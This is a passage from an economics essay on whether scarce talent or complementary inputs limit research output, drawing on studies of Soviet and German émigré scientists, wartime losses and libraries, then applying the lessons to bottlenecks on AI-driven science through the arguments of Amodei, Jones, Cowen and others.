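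Borjas and Doran looked separately at newcomers who earned doctorates at American universities. Students of émigré supervisors published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3 percent of students had such a supervisor, and students of American supervisors whose research resembled Soviet work did worse than before. By a rough calculation, their losses outweighed the gains, so the average new mathematician published slightly less.

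### Fixed posts and limited attention

American mathematicians did gain ideas from the Soviet newcomers. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990, and citations to old Soviet papers also rose.

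Borjas and Doran argue that other limits offset these gains. The most obvious is the number of jobs. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American departments that train PhD students grew from 6,008 to 6,147, or about 2 percent. At the 82 highest-ranked departments, it fell by 3 percent. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired its mathematics department, asked 54 foundations for money to bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all of them refused.

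There were so few new posts that hiring an émigré usually meant somebody else didn't get one. At universities that hired an émigré, mathematicians who had started publishing after 1980 were 10 percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, while older ones, who mostly had permanent jobs, were no more likely to move. Those who left typically went to much less productive departments, where they probably taught more, though some took jobs outside universities, for example on Wall Street.

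Attention is also scarce. Journals have limited space, and the leading people in a field can read only so many papers. When many strong papers appear at once, a reasonably good one that would once have found readers may go unread, and people can't use its theorems if they haven't heard of them.

Borjas and Doran compared 26 countries to separate the effects of limited jobs and limited attention. Mathematicians with Soviet-like research lost more where more émigrés had settled, which points to competition for jobs. They also lost more in countries whose mathematicians publish in the same journals as the rest of the world, which points to competition for attention. Together, the two factors account for about 80 percent of the differences in these losses among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, but less than 40 percent among all 26. With so few countries, this evidence is suggestive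 at best.

Posts and attention complement talent, just as equipment does. American mathematics seems to have had more able people than its departments could employ, at least in the 1990s, when 12 percent of its new PhDs were unemployed in one year.

### New ideas and larger teams

Journals in any country could now translate and print Soviet work, so the ideas could spread without their authors moving. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used this to study the ideas separately from the job market. (Ajay Agrawal is not the Ruchir Agarwal who studied Olympiad contestants.) They compared the three subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet work had been strongest with the three where it had been weakest, and excluded every paper with a Soviet author.

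In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the twenty years before 1990 to 1.78 in the twenty years after. In the Soviet-poor subfields, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the extra growth in the Soviet-rich subfields was about 8 percent. Researchers in those subfields also became more specialised, publishing on 7 percent fewer narrow topics than the trend in the Soviet-poor subfields would imply.

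The explanation they favour is the burden of knowledge, an idea from Benjamin Jones. The more there is to know in a field, the smaller the share one person can master, so researchers specialise and have to work together. Before 1990 a Western mathematician could manage without the Soviet results, but afterwards those results were part of the field and somebody on the team had to know them.

The same pattern appears in Japanese journals, although very few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. This is evidence against the explanation that competition for jobs pushed people to team up. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), the published version, reports that the effect is present outside the United States and unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived nearby. The result depends somewhat on the choice of subfields. It shrinks when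 the Soviet-rich group is larger, and when Agrawal and colleagues ranked all 33 subfields on a continuous scale, they could no longer distinguish it from chance.

Agrawal and colleagues reply to Borjas and Doran about why mathematicians changed how they worked, but they don't refute the finding on output, because they counted authors per paper rather than how many papers each person wrote. Larger teams make the fall in output harder to explain away. Borjas and Doran credit each paper in full to every author, so more joint work should have raised individual counts in Soviet-rich fields, but those counts fell.

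Teams also grew slowly. The difference between the two groups of subfields became statistically clear only around 1998, and it kept widening until the data end in 2010. A study that stopped in 1995 would have found the new competitors but missed most of the change in how people used the new knowledge.

### Chemists who fled Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists, and many chemists among them went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent in the émigrés' research fields after they arrived, relative to the fields of other German chemists. This comparison accounts for the possibility that American patenting might have grown in any field where Germans were active, since Germany had dominated chemistry in the early twentieth century. Patenting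 stayed at the higher level into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to take off in America anyway, so Moser and colleagues also ran the analysis using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. The Nazis dismissed these chemists for being Jewish, so their old specialities shouldn't reflect American prospects. Moser and colleagues still found a substantial increase.

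The 31 percent is a difference between fields, so it may overstate the increase in American invention as a whole. If the émigrés drew American chemists away from other work, part of the gain came at the expense of fields in the comparison group. Patents are a better measure of invention in chemistry than in most sciences. Moser and colleagues could not have used them to study émigré physicists, including those who worked on the atomic bomb, because much of the physicists' work was secret and few of them patented it.

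Skilled refugees arrived in America twice, and their fields grew the first time but apparently not the second. Part of the difference may lie in whom the studies counted. Moser and colleagues found that the émigrés in chemistry raised invention by attracting new researchers to their fields, rather than by making established inventors more productive. Borjas and Doran left such new researchers out of their total for mathematics. Neither study found that the newcomers made established researchers more productive, though only the mathematicians clearly became less productive.

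Neither study tests why chemistry could take in new researchers when mathematics couldn't. The most likely reason is that the number of jobs could grow in chemistry. A chemical company can hire another chemist whenever it expects the resulting products to pay for the salary, and the American chemical industry was expanding, especially during the war. A theorem rarely earns money for its author's university, so the number of posts in pure mathematics depends on university budgets and student numbers. Federal funding for mathematical research at universities fell slightly during the 1990s, after adjusting for inflation.

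Researchers who publish papers also compete for journal space and readers' time, while the patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants. Two chemists with useful new dyes can both get patents and both find buyers. Finally, the chemists brought skills that American industry could apply, whereas the Soviet mathematicians did the same kind of work as their closest American colleagues, often at a higher level.

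### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Researchers can also use the same dismissals to study the departments that the scientists left behind. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares this loss of people with the loss of physical capital from the Allied bombing of German universities during the Second World War. Within the same university system, some departments lost many scientists while others lost none, and bombs destroyed some buildings but missed others.

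Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its physical capital to bombing. The loss of scientists still lowered output in the long run, while the bombing had no lasting effect. Losing star scientists lowered output the most.

With enough money, a university can replace a building within a few years, and a rebuilt laboratory may be more modern. An outstanding scientist is harder to replace, and without one a department may struggle to attract others, so one bad decade can lower the quality of its staff for a generation. In the departments that lost such scientists, the posts remained, but too few equally good people came to fill them. American mathematics in the 1990s, by contrast, had too few posts for the many good people available.

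In earlier work summarised by Borjas and Doran, Waldinger found that doctoral students whose eminent supervisors had to leave did worse in their careers, but colleagues who stayed behind produced as much as before. The departments therefore seem to have lost mainly the dismissed scientists' own work and the training they would have given, and less the stimulation of everyday contact with them. Other researchers found that when a star scientist dies, former co-authors become much less productive, so close collaborators may matter more than colleagues in the same department.

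The comparison doesn't show that brains always matter four times as much as equipment. A tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings don't cost the same, and damage to buildings is only a rough measure of damage to what was inside them. The dismissed scientists also included many of the best people in their fields, so their loss was far greater than that of a random tenth of the staff. And science needed much less equipment in the 1930s than it does now. A particle physicist today can do little without an accelerator, and a biologist may depend on cell lines or animals bred over many years.

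More recent accidents suggest that some equipment is as hard to replace as people. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler studied scientists whose laboratories had suffered fires, explosions, floods or other disasters. Those who lost only general equipment, which they could buy again, soon recovered. Those who lost specialised equipment or materials, built up over years for a particular line of research, published less for a long time. The disasters also took up scientists' time and perhaps lowered their morale, so the lost equipment does not explain the whole drop in publications.

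In most modern wars, science loses brains, equipment and access at the same time. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, report that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22 percent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction, and collaboration with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40 percent. The 10 percent drop can't be divided among these causes, and it also includes the effects of power cuts, military service and fear.

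### Cutting off and opening up access

Researchers can keep their talent, posts and equipment and still lose access to what others have discovered. During the First World War, Allied scientists largely stopped exchanging work with scientists in Germany and its partner countries, and a boycott of German and Austrian science continued after the fighting ended. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that scientists cited recent foreign research less after 1914 and that the titles of papers from different countries grew less alike, a sign that scientists were no longer following the same developments.

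Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from home. A war lowers everyone's output, but it should otherwise hurt both groups about equally. The researchers conclude that the break reduced the production of basic science and its use in new technology. The main worry is that scientists who depended on foreign work may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have worked in fields that armies found less useful, or lost foreign students and collaborators as well as journals.

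Libraries are a gentler test because they bring knowledge to people who lacked it. Around 1900, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for public libraries in American towns. Berkes and Nencka's *Knowledge Access* compares towns that built a library with towns that qualified for a grant but turned it down, and finds that patenting rose more in the towns with libraries. The towns that refused may have been less ambitious in other ways, though both groups had qualified for grants.

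Furman, Nagler and Watzinger studied a narrower kind of access in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*. In the last decades before the internet, the American patent office placed collections of patents in libraries around the country, which saved local inventors a long journey to read them. Patenting increased near these libraries compared with areas that had a different kind of government document library. The effect disappeared once people could read patents online, as we would expect if the documents themselves, rather than some other advantage of those places, had caused it.

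The libraries are the most encouraging of these cases for the debate about talent. Nobody sent new scientists to the towns or built them laboratories, so the extra inventions must have come mostly from people who were already there and had lacked information. But some of the people who patented more may have been inventing already and only learned how to file for patents. An invention that seems new in a small town may also be worth little elsewhere.

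### What was scarce, and for how long

| What changed | Field and setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians added | American mathematics after 1992 | Overlapping Americans published less; no clear rise in total |
| Ideas released | Theoretical mathematics after 1990 | Teams about 8% larger in Soviet-rich subfields, after a delay |
| Chemists added | American chemistry after 1933 | 31% more patents in émigré fields, lasting into the 1950s |
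| 10% of scientists lost | German universities after 1933 | Output down 0.2 standard deviations, lasting |
| 10% of physical capital lost | German universities in the Second World War | Output down 0.05 standard deviations, temporary |
| Laboratory contents lost | Modern laboratories after disasters | Lasting loss only for specialised items |
| Foreign research cut off | Science after 1914 | Less basic science and less use of it in technology |
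| Libraries opened | American towns and cities | More local patenting |

The effects in the table are measured in different units, so they can't be ranked by size, but they show that the scarce input differs between fields and changes over time. Extra chemists helped where industry could employ them, while extra mathematicians had to compete for a fixed number of posts. Departments that were bombed lacked buildings for some years, but those that lost scientists to dismissals lacked good people for far longer, because universities can rebuild faster than they can train and attract outstanding scientists. Measuring only the first few years would therefore overstate the importance of inputs that money can replace.

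These shocks are also tiny compared with what people expect of AI. The Soviet émigrés increased the number of active American mathematicians by about 1 percent, or by less than 3 percent when weighted by citations, and Waldinger's estimates are for losses of 10 percent. A thousandfold increase in cognition is a different kind of event, so economists can learn very little about it from small shocks, even if they measure them perfectly.

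In the two-input formula with equal weights, a 10 percent increase in cognition raises output by 4.8 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 4.9 percent if it is 2. No historical study could detect that difference, although the two elasticities give very different outputs after a thousandfold increase in cognition.

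## Which human barriers would also hold back AI

No past event resembles a thousandfold increase in cognition, so people who doubt that AI will change much often argue by analogy with wasted human talent. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Much human ability goes unused.
2. If ability were truly scarce, somebody would seek it out and use it.
3. Other inputs must therefore be what limits output.
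4. AI needs those same inputs.
5. Abundant AI cognition will therefore add little.

Lost inventors, and Olympiad contestants who never become mathematicians, are good evidence that much ability goes unused. The other steps are less secure.

### Why nobody picks up the talent

Companies may leave gifted people idle even when more gifted people would be worth a lot to them, because they may be unable to find the talent, pay to develop it, move it somewhere useful or keep enough of the proceeds. Idle talent is therefore weaker evidence of low value than oil that a company has found but chosen not to drill for.

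Talent is hard to identify in childhood. So few children become inventors, even among those with high maths scores, that a company sponsoring promising eight-year-olds would mostly pick children who never went on to invent anything.

An obviously talented student may still be unable to borrow for a degree. Suppose the degree costs $200,000 and raises earnings by $50,000 a year for forty years, starting ten years from now. At 5 percent interest, the extra earnings are worth about $530,000 today, so the degree is an excellent investment. But a bank can't repossess an education if the student stops paying, and a company can't own a person's future work the way it owns a machine.

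Adults with useful skills often can't move to the employers who want them. American employers would hire more workers from poor countries, at several times what those workers earn at home, but immigration law keeps most of them out.

Finally, the buyer may not keep enough of the gain. Companies capture so little of an invention's value that searching for future inventors could be worthwhile for society and still lose a company money.

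The oil argument works better for the mathematicians looking for jobs in America in the 1990s. Universities could see their ability, somebody had already paid for their training, and many were in the country, yet departments didn't create posts for them. But universities earn little from theorems, so the lack of posts doesn't prove the theorems were worth little.

Companies can own AI, borrow against it and use it almost anywhere, and they are now spending heavily on data centres to run it. They may be wrong about the profits, but their spending is evidence of demand for more cognition.

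### Before and after training

Other inputs also limit what talented people produce, but many of them, such as good schools and contact with inventors, are inputs to *training*. Without them, the economy has too few trained people. AI developers sell cognition that is already trained, so talent wasted for lack of training is a reason to expect AI to be valuable.

The sceptic needs cases where trained people still produced little, such as the Fulbright fellows who had to return to poorer countries after their American doctorates. The table sorts the main barriers by whether they would affect AI.

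| Barrier | Effect on people | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of childhood exposure | Able children never consider the work | Hardly any, but a user must think of giving AI the task |
| Schooling costs | Families or states pay again for every child | Developers pay once, then make copies |
| Discrimination by group | Schools and employers turn people away | Little of this kind, but some people distrust all AI |
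| Migration limits | Workers can't reach the best workplaces | Few, because software travels by cable |
| Equipment and experiments | Scientists wait for results | Same wait |
| Missing data | Nobody can analyse what nobody has measured | Same gap |
| Trust and liability | Somebody must answer for mistakes | Often worse, because software can't pay damages |
| Legal permission | Regulators must approve products | Same, and the law reserves some jobs for people |
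| Unwilling users | Customers and colleagues resist new methods | Same |

Copying a trained model reduces the cost of schooling more than any other barrier. If one specialist's education costs $200,000, educating a thousand costs $200 million. If a model costs $1 billion to train and runs as a million copies, training costs $1,000 per copy, though each copy also needs chips and electricity.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) similarly lists experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation as inputs that even very powerful AI mostly doesn't supply. They matter more in some fields than in others, as two thought experiments show.

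### Ramanujan without Hardy

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras who had largely taught himself mathematics from books. In 1913 he sent pages of formulas to G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Cambridge, who saw how good they were and helped bring him to England. If Hardy had thrown the letter away, Ramanujan would have had the same ability, but the world would probably have got much less mathematics from it.

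An AI system with Ramanujan's talent would already know the modern literature and would not need a scholarship or passage to England. Somebody would still have to establish which of its formulas were true, though software can do much of this work in mathematics. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that checking a candidate mathematical solution takes almost no resources, so AI can generate and test huge numbers of them.

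AI can also help people understand the results. Noah Smith recounts in Noahpinion that an AI model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him follow the solution. Readers' attention is harder to expand. The Soviet émigrés' papers had to compete for attention at only a few hundred a year, and AI could produce far more.

### A thousand biologists

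A thousand copies of a leading biologist, given every published paper but no laboratory, would make progress for a while by catching errors, reanalysing old data and connecting findings that no single reader had put together. Eventually, most of their questions would depend on measurements that nobody had made. They would also have the same blind spots, so the thousandth copy would add much less than the second.

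AI systems with only one laboratory could choose its experiments from a much better list. If most experiments today are poorly chosen, they might learn several times as much from the same number of experiments. They could test a thousand ideas at once if they had a thousand laboratories.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have tried a small version of this, described by Alexus Smith, Wong and colleagues in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected the AI model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to make a test protein more cheaply from a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals. In the first round, GPT-5 designed 7,502 mixtures using only what it had learned in training. In later rounds it also had the results of earlier ones. Costs fell with each round, and after six months the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein,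 compared with $698 for the best published one.

Cost and yield improved sharply in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and the paper describing the published recipe. But they had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better thinking.

Before GPT-5 had access to the paper, it proposed several ingredients that were important in the published recipe, but it couldn't test them until people had bought them. It also suggested enzymes, but most of them weren't for sale. OpenAI (2026) cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* that the result covers one protein in one system, and that experienced people still had to handle reagents and improve the procedures.

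Other automated laboratories also need people. Scientists in Shanghai built AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn written requests into DNA experiments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that people configured it, prepared its reagents and dealt with some equipment failures. Zhang Mengran describes a Google prototype in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026). The system appeared to have found a better molecule until a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. Without a laboratory, the mistake could have gone unnoticed. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

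Judgement is also still scarce. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. In September 2026 the best agents met about two in five of the criteria, which came from what each laboratory had decided and may not reflect the best choice. These agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. If agents choose experiments badly, better cognition would get more out of the same equipment.

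### Build it, buy it or go around it

People look for ways around a shortage, and capable AI would help them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects in *Machines of Loving Grace* that intelligence will increasingly provide ways around other limits. Whether it can do so for a particular shortage depends on what is missing.

AI can help build some inputs, for example by designing laboratory robots and writing their software. These robots can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team needs for dozens. Robots already run experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, although graduate students still have to repair them, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

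Other inputs can be bought, but only if the economy can produce enough of them. *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that medicine advances slowly mainly because the world economy is too small to supply the infrastructure medicine needs. If this is right, AI that only designs drugs will do little for medicine, while AI that expands the whole economy could do a great deal.

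Clinical trials are harder to build or buy. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo responds to Amodei's suggestion that better drug design might shorten trials to a year. A better molecule is more likely to work, she argues, but the trial still takes time because patients have to join it, take the drug and live long enough afterwards for doctors to see its effects.

Osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, is a good test of her argument. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and 84 percent of its large final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Better prediction has not made up for the cost of trials. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

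Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring bone density instead of fractures, since density changes sooner. Getting this measure accepted as a substitute took twelve years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process more than any lack of scientific ability. AI could help find such measures, but companies would still have to share their data and regulators would have to accept the measures.

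Companies can also run trials in countries with easier rules. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Industry leaders told Teslo that this lets trials start about twice as fast as in the United States. Early trials also provide the human data that AI needs to design better drugs. But moving a trial doesn't shorten the wait for a chronic disease to develop.

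### AI will follow the money too

Even where the other inputs are available, companies will assign AI to the most profitable work, as they do with people. Santoro (2026) writes in ProMarket that investors put billions into using AI to find molecules, although finding them was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine. The first sizeable group of AI-designed drugs reached final-stage trials only in 2026.

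Returns also differ between diseases. Teslo cites research on blood cancers, for which American regulators usually accept early measures of success, so trials are shorter. Private companies invested 112 percent more in research on blood cancers than on solid tumours, for which such measures are less common. Bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raised investment by an estimated 7 to 23 percent. An AI system that can help with either kind of cancer will probably work more on the one with shorter trials, even if treatments for the other would benefit patients more.

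Cheaper cognition would make some neglected work affordable. If a month of expert analysis costs $100 instead of $20,000, a charity can study a disease that no company would study, though it would still have to fund a billion-dollar trial. Lobbyists and patent litigants could also use cheap AI, so the problem Baumol described, in which able people benefit themselves at others' expense, could recur with machines.

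### Clean water and committees

Cowen's example of water in sub-Saharan Africa, from Patel's interview *Tyler Cowen*, is persuasive because engineers already know how to supply clean water. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, develops the same example in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. Residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear automation, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama accepts that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, but thinks it would have no way to overcome them.

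This is good evidence that cognition does little to spread a known technology when people with power object. It is much weaker evidence about problems nobody has solved, such as Alzheimer's disease, where there is no finished design for a government to adopt. New inventions can also avoid old obstacles. Mobile phones spread across Africa without state telephone companies having to lay wires to every house.

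Fukuyama also argues that product designers have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and that no superintelligence could simulate material objects well enough to replace this. He is probably right that some testing will always be necessary, but a company that needs ten prototypes instead of a hundred still saves a lot of time.

Cowen told Patel that IQ matters less for success than a rare bundle of traits. Very successful people, he said, score about nine out of ten in eight or nine areas, are exceptional in one, and have great determination. Patel replied that AI would be conscientious as well as clever and would work around the clock. Cowen agreed that AI would be clever and conscientious, but still expected it to raise growth only slightly.

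If bundles of useful traits are what is scarce, copying makes AI more valuable. Suppose each of eight useful traits occurs in one person in ten, independently of the others. Only one person in 100 million would have all eight. Real traits tend to occur together, so the full bundle is less rare than that. Still, a developer who built an AI system with all eight could copy it as often as customers wanted.

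Cowen's other reply was to invite Patel to sit with a committee at a mid-tier state university that was planning how to use AI in the curriculum. He said the committee would have no trouble writing a report, but getting a university to change is difficult. He also expects opposition to grow as AI starts to alter daily life, because parents have raised their children for a different world.

Cowen later argued that where the weakest performer determines a team's results, humans will soon be the weakest performers, and much of the extra machine intelligence will be wasted. A company can avoid this by taking people out of the task, and a new company with no existing committees may do so first. Taking people out is much harder in a public hospital or a government department, where a competitor can't simply start up.

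By Cowen's rough figures, government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the American economy and might take thirty years to adapt. His forecast of half a percentage point of extra growth depends on more than their slowness. If these sectors grew by 2 percent a year and the rest by 20 percent, the whole economy would at first grow by 11 percent. His forecast also requires either much slower growth in the rest of the economy or a rapid fall in its share of spending as its products become cheap. Economists call this second effect cost disease, in which sectors whose productivity barely improves take up a growing share of the economy.

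### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet took the analogy further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that people with extraordinary IQs don't in practice solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable or gain great power over their surroundings, as they would if brainpower determined what people could do. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing or science to work with. Chollet concluded that our environment, not our brains, is the bottleneck, and that AI would face the same bottleneck.

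MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. He argued that the careers of geniuses reveal little about a mind with a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, because even Einstein's brain didn't differ that much. Likewise, the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't reach the moon. AlphaGo Zero, a program that had no human games to learn from, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

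Yudkowsky is right that differences between people can't set a limit for machines. The Go example supports him less well, because a program can play millions of games very cheaply and know at once who won, while a biologist lacks such cheap, immediate feedback. The chimpanzee comparison is also open to doubt. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans pulled ahead by going from nothing to something, such as by acquiring symbolic language, and that this step can't happen a second time.

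Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would absorb some of the benefit. He guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster, without new physical experiments, might speed up their progress fiftyfold. That would be only 5 percent of the increase in thinking speed, but it would still transform the field. He guessed that making processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. In the two-input formula with equal weights, these guesses correspond to elasticities of about 1.1 for the researchers and 0.7 for the processors. He and Chollet therefore disagree about whether the elasticity for thinking is above or below one, and neither offers a measurement.

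In March 2026 Chollet made a different claim, that intelligence itself has an upper bound. He defines it as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into an ability to handle new situations. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which barely matters past some point. He accepts that machines have faster processing and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from computers and other tools.

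The blogger Alex Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a notebook can store 500 variables but can't help its owner think about all of them together. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among many of their parts. This is a fair objection to Chollet's point about tools, but it doesn't show how many important problems are like protein folding. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

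### The glass that nobody can explain

Noah Smith thinks Chollet may be right that machines will never be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, but he still expects large gains. His simplest reason is that machines can be copied. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's 2017 essay, had similarly argued that simulating a larger population of average people at higher speed would accelerate science.

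Smith's more original argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss can fully explain how the company makes them so smooth. The method consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees, so a rival can't steal it by hacking a computer or hiring a few engineers.

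Smith suggests that a factory could record its workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, then use AI to propose small changes, test them and keep those that work. American companies might then learn in years what Chinese refiners of rare-earth metals took four decades to work out. The AI would need to handle far more data than the workers can, and far more quickly, but it would not need to be cleverer than they are. Smith also speculates that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too diffuse for a person to grasp but that a machine could use, as machines already use the patterns of human language.

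One reader of Noahpinion called the idea about tacit knowledge speculative, and noted that engineers already control many systems they don't fully understand by using simple rules that correct errors quickly. Smith's factory also needs complementary inputs, including sensors, trial runs and workers willing to wear the gloves. But every batch in a running factory serves as an experiment, and the owner keeps much of the gain from a better process, neither of which is true of a thirty-year study of ageing.

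## Why better thinking can meet a ceiling in research

An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei uses this example to explain the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much and how soon being smarter helps with a given task. He imagines AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would still slow them down.

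Amodei lists five limits. Cells, animals and people respond at their own pace. Some data don't exist, so particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even far more computing power extends forecasts of them only slightly. Laws and habits restrict what anyone can do. Physics also sets limits, such as how many transistors fit on a chip.

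Amodei still guesses that AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei chose these examples with hindsight, which makes them weaker evidence. He also blames some delays on other scientists' failure to support promising ideas, which is a shortage of money and attention more than of intelligence.

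### A laboratory's list of tasks

Benjamin Jones turns Amodei's phrase into a formula in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research on any outcome, such as survival from a particular cancer, as a long list of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person would.

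The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. Jones measures the bottlenecks with a parameter, θ, which works like r in the two-input CES formula. When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic average of the work done on each task. As θ approaches negative infinity, the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions.

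Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, and the machines become 1 percent better at what they already do. The laboratory can now get the same work from them for about 1 percent less, which frees about a third of 1 percent of its budget. In Jones's model, progress rises in proportion to the budget, so spreading the savings across all the tasks speeds up research by about a third of 1 percent. A small change in how the laboratory divides its money would add almost nothing, because it had already chosen the best division. For a small improvement, the percentage gain in research speed is therefore about the percentage improvement in the machines multiplied by their share of spending.

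Machines account for at most about a third of research spending in the United States and other OECD countries, because labour makes up roughly two-thirds and the rest also includes buildings and materials. The return from improving machines also shrinks as they get better. When tasks can't easily replace one another, cheaper machine work takes up less and less of the budget, so each further improvement frees less money.

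### Unlimited and nearly free

For simplicity, suppose machines and people start out equally cost-effective, so the laboratory spends the same amount on every task. AI does half of the tasks, then becomes unlimited and nearly free. The laboratory can now move all its money to the other half and do twice as much work on each of those tasks. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, progress doubles, and any AI work beyond twice the original amount is wasted.

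At a θ of −1, the extra AI work still has some value. Half of the tasks now get 2 units of work each and the other half get an unlimited amount. The harmonic mean of 2 and infinity is 4, so progress per dollar is four times as fast.

If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the laboratory can spend ten times as much on each of the rest. Progress becomes 10 times as fast with fixed proportions and 100 times as fast at a θ of −1. The general formulas are:

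gain with fixed proportions = 1 / (1 − AI's share of tasks)

gain at θ = −1 is 1 / (1 − AI's share of tasks)²

Jones said in a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), that perfecting half the tasks would only double progress, because the harmonic average of 1 and infinity is 2. That calculation leaves out the money that a laboratory can move to the other half.

By these formulas, Amodei's tenfold guess for biology requires AI to do about 68 percent of the tasks at a θ of −1, or 90 percent with fixed proportions. Amodei assumes AI will do a very large share of tasks, because his "virtual biologist" performs or directs nearly everything biologists do, including experiments. He and Jones could therefore agree about bottlenecks and still expect very different results.

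In Jones's model, a laboratory can always get more of a task done by spending more on it. This is too optimistic, because spending more can't make a mouse age faster. Delays of this kind are why Amodei doubts that AI could produce a century of biological progress in one year. On the other hand, Jones's ceilings apply to progress per dollar. Research makes up only about 3 percent of the economy, so a society that got four times as much progress from each dollar could also decide to spend more on research.

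### More tasks or more ability

Machines usually start out better than people at the tasks they do. In one of Jones's examples, they do half the tasks but account for only a third of the spending. At a θ of −1, this means machines are about four times as cost-effective at their tasks as people are at theirs. The table uses his formula to show how many times faster research in this laboratory becomes, per dollar, when machines take over more tasks, get better at all the tasks they do, or both.

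| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

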